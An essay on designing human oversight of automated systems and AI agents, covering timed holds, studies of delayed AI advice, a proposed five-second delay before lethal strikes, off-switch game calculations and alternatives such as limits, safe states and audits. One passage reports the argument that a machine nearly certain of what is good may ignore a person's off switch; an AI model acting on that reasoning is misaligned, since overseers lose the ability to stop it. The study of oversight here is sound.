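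This hold delayed the braking while the car kept moving, although a hold is supposed to delay a dangerous action. The same pause would be harmless before a parked car pulls out into traffic, because the car would be standing still.

In its summary, the NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor management of safety risks as a contributing factor. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own automatic brakes, which might have prevented the crash or made it less severe, and had reduced the crew from two operators to one. After the crash, it restored the automatic brakes and the second operator, gradually removed the pause, and installed a camera system that alerts operators who look away for several seconds.

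### When a hold helps

A hold gives someone a real chance to prevent harm only under four conditions:

- The person knows that the hold has begun.
- They have evidence that separates a good action from a bad one, or can get it in time.
- They can cancel or change the action.
- Nothing gets much worse while they decide.

*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes a case that can meet all four. A program in a factory predicts that a pump will fail and orders a replacement. Before the order goes out, somebody checks whether the pump is failing and whether replacing it is worth the cost. The check may take an hour, but a working pump will usually last that long.

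Agents often fail the third condition by asking only after they have done something irreversible, which *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls "notification rather than control". An agent that asks whether to send an email should therefore stop after drafting it and wait for an answer.

The designer must also decide what happens if nobody responds. If a payment goes through after ten minutes unless someone objects, a supervisor who is at lunch has in effect approved it. If the payment needs explicit approval, the supervisor's absence only delays it.

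### Does waiting make people think?

People may meet all four conditions and still spend the hold thinking about something else. In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019), people made simple visual judgements with advice from a fast or slow algorithm. When it was slow, they followed good advice more and bad advice somewhat less. In interviews, participants said they used the wait to think about the task and compare their own method with the algorithm's.

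In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues compared waiting with other ways of encouraging thought. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI offered suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. Some participants saw each suggestion at once. Others waited 30 seconds for it, had to answer before seeing it, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The table shows the results when the AI was wrong.

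| Result | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Suggestion delayed or withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to replace | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

Bad suggestions lowered people's scores by 41 percentage points, and delaying or withholding suggestions reduced that loss by 19 points. The three methods of delaying or withholding them did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that waiting itself helped. Across all the questions, people did about equally well whether they saw suggestions immediately or later, probably because those who were more careful also rejected some good suggestions.

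A pause may work better when people have something to examine. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people with high trust in an AI had to wait 10 seconds after seeing its advice before they could decide, and they followed bad advice less often. People with low trust saw the message "AI is thinking" for 10 seconds before the advice appeared, and this did not make them more willing to accept good advice.

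Studies of longer thinking times give mixed results. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), people given up to 25 seconds moved further away from wrong predictions than people given 10. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts assessing pathology images relied more on an AI's advice under time pressure. But *Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that people who deliberated longer rejected more advice, both correct and wrong. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), a simple disclaimer helped more than changes that kept people looking at the advice for longer.

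Delayed advice can also arrive too late to use. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested this with simulated medical emergencies. The computer had a wrong recommendation for 102 decisions, and in 31 of them participants had answered and moved on before it appeared. Only two switched to a wrong answer after seeing it. The delay protected people from bad advice, but anyone who moves on early will miss good advice too. People may also resent being slowed down. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the designs that best reduce overreliance are often the ones users find most frustrating.

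A delay can also change people's opinion of an answer without giving them any evidence about it. Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn’t Always Perceived as Better* describes an experiment in which 240 people received the same chatbot answers after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. They rated the slower answers as more useful and, according to WSN (2026), a student newspaper at New York University, more intelligent. By contrast, Maastricht University's *A system’s response time and its psychological consequences* reports nine studies in which people thought less of algorithms that were slow to make predictions about matters such as sports and sales. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) found that longer waits did not detectably improve people's opinion of answers, although people judged answers more harshly when they appeared all at once than when the same answers appeared gradually. A designer who adds a delay and measures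 only trust could therefore mistake a better impression of the answers for better oversight.

### Five seconds before a strike

In 2026 Jacqueline Viteznik, an analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposed a legal minimum of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* sets out her case, beginning with a naval officer who has time to read a program's 94 per cent confidence score but not to ask what the other 6 per cent contains.

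The proposal excludes systems that stop incoming munitions and would let commanders waive the minimum delay when they had to. Some exclusion is necessary, because an anti-ship missile can cross the effective range of a Phalanx gun in five seconds.

Viteznik bases the five-second figure on two kinds of research. In studies of automated cars, drivers with less than about three seconds could not gain even a minimal understanding of the situation, and their understanding kept improving until about seven seconds. In studies of combat, positions that were about ten seconds out of date made it significantly harder to identify targets. Five seconds falls between these limits.

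Neither limit applies easily to a hold. A driver looks directly at the road, while the officer sees a program's conclusion and may need to find out how it was reached. Lu and colleagues' participants also needed 7 to 12 seconds just to learn where the surrounding cars were. The upper limit exists because information gets old, but a display can keep updating during a hold, so the information on it need not be ten seconds old after a ten-second wait.

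At an ordinary reading speed, the officer could read about 20 words in five seconds. That's enough time to read the recommendation and perhaps a short sentence of evidence, but not to check whether a radio signal came from the ship in the picture. The 20-second checks that an anonymous source described in Israel would be four times as long as the rule requires. If 60 recommendations arrived together and their separate five-second clocks started together, one officer would have a twelfth of a second per target.

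ARI concedes that five seconds might not have saved the Tornado. It says the Patriot crew had less than ten seconds, whereas the British inquiry put the figure at about a minute. In either case, the crew needed better information as well as time.

The proposed minimum delay would still prevent a system from attacking as soon as it makes a recommendation, and inspectors could check compliance from the system's records. It would be harder to evade than the Pentagon's requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which sets no time. The delay would improve oversight more if the law also specified what evidence the officer must see and how many targets one person may review at once.

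### What is a hold worth?

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine has a reason to let people switch it off. The robot in its model can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person's decision. The action is worth *U* to the person, but the robot doesn't know *U* exactly. If the person always allows good actions and stops bad ones, waiting is never worse than the other choices, and it is better whenever the robot is unsure whether *U* is positive.

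The same reasoning gives the value of a hold when the robot would otherwise act. A perfect check doesn't change the outcome of a good action and prevents all the loss from a bad one, so its value is the average loss it prevents, counting good actions as zero.

Now let *U* follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. Then *U* = *m* + *sz*, where *z* is a standard normal variable, and the action is bad when *z* is less than −*m*/*s*. To find the average loss, add up −*m* − *sz* over those cases, weighted by their probability:

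- The −*m* part gives −*m*(1 − Φ(*m*/*s*)), since 1 − Φ(*m*/*s*) is the probability of a bad action.
- The −*sz* part gives *s*φ(*m*/*s*).

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point, and Φ is the share of the curve to the left of it. Together:

value of a perfect check = *s*φ(*m*/*s*) − *m*(1 − Φ(*m*/*s*))

| Average value of the action | Share of actions that are bad | Value of a perfect check |
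|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.399*s* |
| 0.5*s* | 31% | 0.198*s* |
| *s* | 16% | 0.083*s* |
| 2*s* | 2.3% | 0.0085*s* |

If an action is worth $1,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $1,000, a perfect check is worth about $83. If the average rises to $2,000, the check is worth only about $8.50. As a company's machine improves, the company will therefore see less reason to pay for checking, even if the remaining mistakes are serious.

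Real reviewers miss things. If a reviewer catches a share *q* of the bad actions, whatever their size, and never stops a good one, then

net value of a hold = *q* × value of a perfect check − cost of waiting

People in Anthropic's experiment caught 13.6 per cent of bad actions. With the $83 check, a reviewer who catches that share saves about $11 per action, so the hold is worthwhile only if waiting costs less than that.

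False alarms can outweigh the benefit of catching bad actions. In the same example, the good actions contribute an average of $1,083 and the bad ones take away $83. A reviewer who caught every bad action but also blocked 8 per cent of the good ones at random would lose about $87 to save $83. The loss is smaller if people can approve a blocked action later.

The formula also helps in choosing how long a hold should last. Suppose waiting costs 10 cents a second, and reviewers catch no bad actions within 10 seconds, half within a minute, and 60 per cent within ten minutes. A 10-second hold then loses $1, a one-minute hold gains about $36, and a ten-minute hold loses $10. A hold that is too short can be worse than none, because it adds the cost of waiting without providing any oversight.

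Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also argue that a robot may do better to ignore a person who judges badly if it is nearly certain what is good for them. In their example, a self-driving car taking a lone toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. But an overconfident machine could reach the same conclusion about a competent adult.

Assuming that an action's payoffs follow a bell curve, or normal distribution, can badly understate the value of checking for rare disasters. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) generalises the off-switch game to other distributions and calls the normal assumption typically unrealistic. Consider an action that gains $1,000 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses $500,000 in the other. The action is worth $499 on average, and a check that always prevented the loss would add $500. Someone might know only the average and the one-in-a-thousand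 failure rate. If they assumed a bell curve, they would value the same check at less than 5 cents.

### Control without a quick reaction

When a hold would be too short or too expensive, people can exercise control before the machine acts, after it acts, or between stages.

| Mechanism | When people exercise control | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limits set in advance | Before the machine starts | People may set them too loosely |
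| Reversible or staged action | After seeing early results | Some effects are permanent |
| Automatic safe state | When they design the machine | There may be no safe state |
| Safety systems that work without operators for the first minutes | When they design the plant | Operators can still interfere |
| Timed escalation | While a problem continues | The delays add up |
| Later audit | After the action | The first victims get no protection |

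Limits such as the capital limit that could have stopped Knight's program, or the price limits that halt trading, work at machine speed. But people may be poor at writing rules about which actions to allow. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some participants wrote four rules for an AI agent before a simulated day of 18 actions, while others approved actions one at a time. In the first sample, the rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach (actions beyond what the agent should have done) than one-at-a-time approval did. Only 16 people in that sample wrote rules, but the full results were similar. When the agent still asked about overreaching actions, the rule-writers approved 67 per cent of them, compared with 40 per cent for the others, possibly because the rule-writers assumed that their rules had already removed the danger.

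Designers can combine stopping points with limits on what a system will do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes how OpenAI's Operator agent asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some tasks.

Carrying out an action in stages limits the damage while people find out whether it works. If a company first gives new software to 1 per cent of its customers for a day, an unforeseen fault reaches only those customers. Reversing an action also takes preparation, since a company can restore deleted records only if it kept a copy.

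Some interventions can be temporary. Herrmann describes a driver who stops an automatic parking system while small children walk past. The system then resumes by itself, so the driver can't forget to switch it back on. A person may be more willing to interrupt a machine if a mistaken interruption delays the job by half a minute than if it ends the job.

An automatic safe state protects people who don't respond at all. Arizona's rules for self-driving cars give a complete stop as an example of such a state. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), recommends that systems halt or change what they are doing when conditions exceed their abilities. It also warns that a system may detect its own uncertainty and still not hand over control. Some machines cannot stop safely. Switching off an airliner in flight, for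 example, puts it in more danger.

Nuclear engineers assume that operators will be slow. In many safety analyses, they count on no help from operators in the first minutes after an accident begins, so the plant's automatic systems must keep it safe alone. This period is commonly 30 minutes, though some American analyses have used 10. If a reactor needs 200 litres of cooling water a second, the designer must provide a tank that holds 360,000 litres to give operators 30 minutes to think.

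This practice doesn't stop operators from acting sooner, and the extra time helps only if they use it to find out what is happening. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the emergency pumps started automatically, but a misleading water gauge convinced the operators that the reactor had too much water. They cut the flow within about five minutes, and part of the core melted.

The British cybernetician Stafford Beer used time limits to decide who should deal with a problem. In the early 1970s he designed Cybersyn for Salvador Allende's government, as a system for managing Chile's nationalised industries. Factories sent figures to Santiago by telex, and a computer checked them for unusual changes. The system was meant to alert the factory first and give it a set time to fix the problem. If the problem continued, the alert would go to the next level of management, and eventually to the government.

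Beer's timer made the supervisors wait. Ministers could see a factory's figures within a day, but they could not overrule its manager until he had had a chance to fix the fault. The time limits have to suit the problem. If three levels each get two days, the government hears after six, which may be soon enough for a shortage of spare parts but not for a chemical leak. The 1973 coup ended the project before anyone could test it properly.

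A later audit can find problems that are invisible in single cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight from systemic oversight, in which people review results over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign the system. For example, a radiologist may correct one report, while a colleague studying thousands notices that the program has become less accurate. If 1 per cent of decisions are wrong, an auditor who checks 100 at random has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake. But at that rate, a system that makes 1,000 decisions a day will make about 70 mistakes between weekly audits, so audits work best when people can still correct the mistakes they find.

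### Choosing a mechanism

Designers can choose among these mechanisms separately for each harmful action a machine might take:

1. Estimate the time available under bad but realistic conditions, starting from a sign that a supervisor could actually notice.
2. Measure intervention time with real supervisors who have had hours of uneventful watching and their usual number of machines. Use a time that nearly all of them can meet, not the average.
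3. If intervention takes too long, find out whether the machine can wait safely. If it can, add a hold long enough to close the gap.
4. Find out whether people can reverse the harm, how long they have to do it and what it would cost.
5. Choose a mechanism from the table below.
6. Plant some bad actions, count how many the supervisors catch and how many good ones they block, and compare the benefit with the cost of waiting.
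7. Repeat the test whenever the machine becomes faster, takes on new tasks or runs in larger numbers.

| | People can reverse the harm | People can't reverse the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time to intervene, including any hold | Let the machine act unless someone objects, and audit the results | Require explicit approval, and treat silence as refusal |
| Too little time to intervene | Set limits, act in stages and correct mistakes afterwards | Use strict limits and an automatic safe state, or forbid the action if these aren't enough |

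*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring how well people detect problems, how well and how quickly they intervene, how much effort this takes and whether the system recovers, instead of just checking that an approval button exists.

Under the procedure, a company's AI agent would face different controls for different tasks. It could reorganise files freely if the company kept copies, and issue refunds up to a daily limit with a weekly audit. A large payment to a new supplier can usually wait a day, so it should need approval from someone who has seen the invoice. Deleting the only backup is quick and irreversible, so the agent should not have permission to do it.

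Uber's car had about a second to prevent an irreversible harm, too little time for its operator to intervene. The procedure would have called for immediate automatic braking, with better sensors to reduce false alarms.
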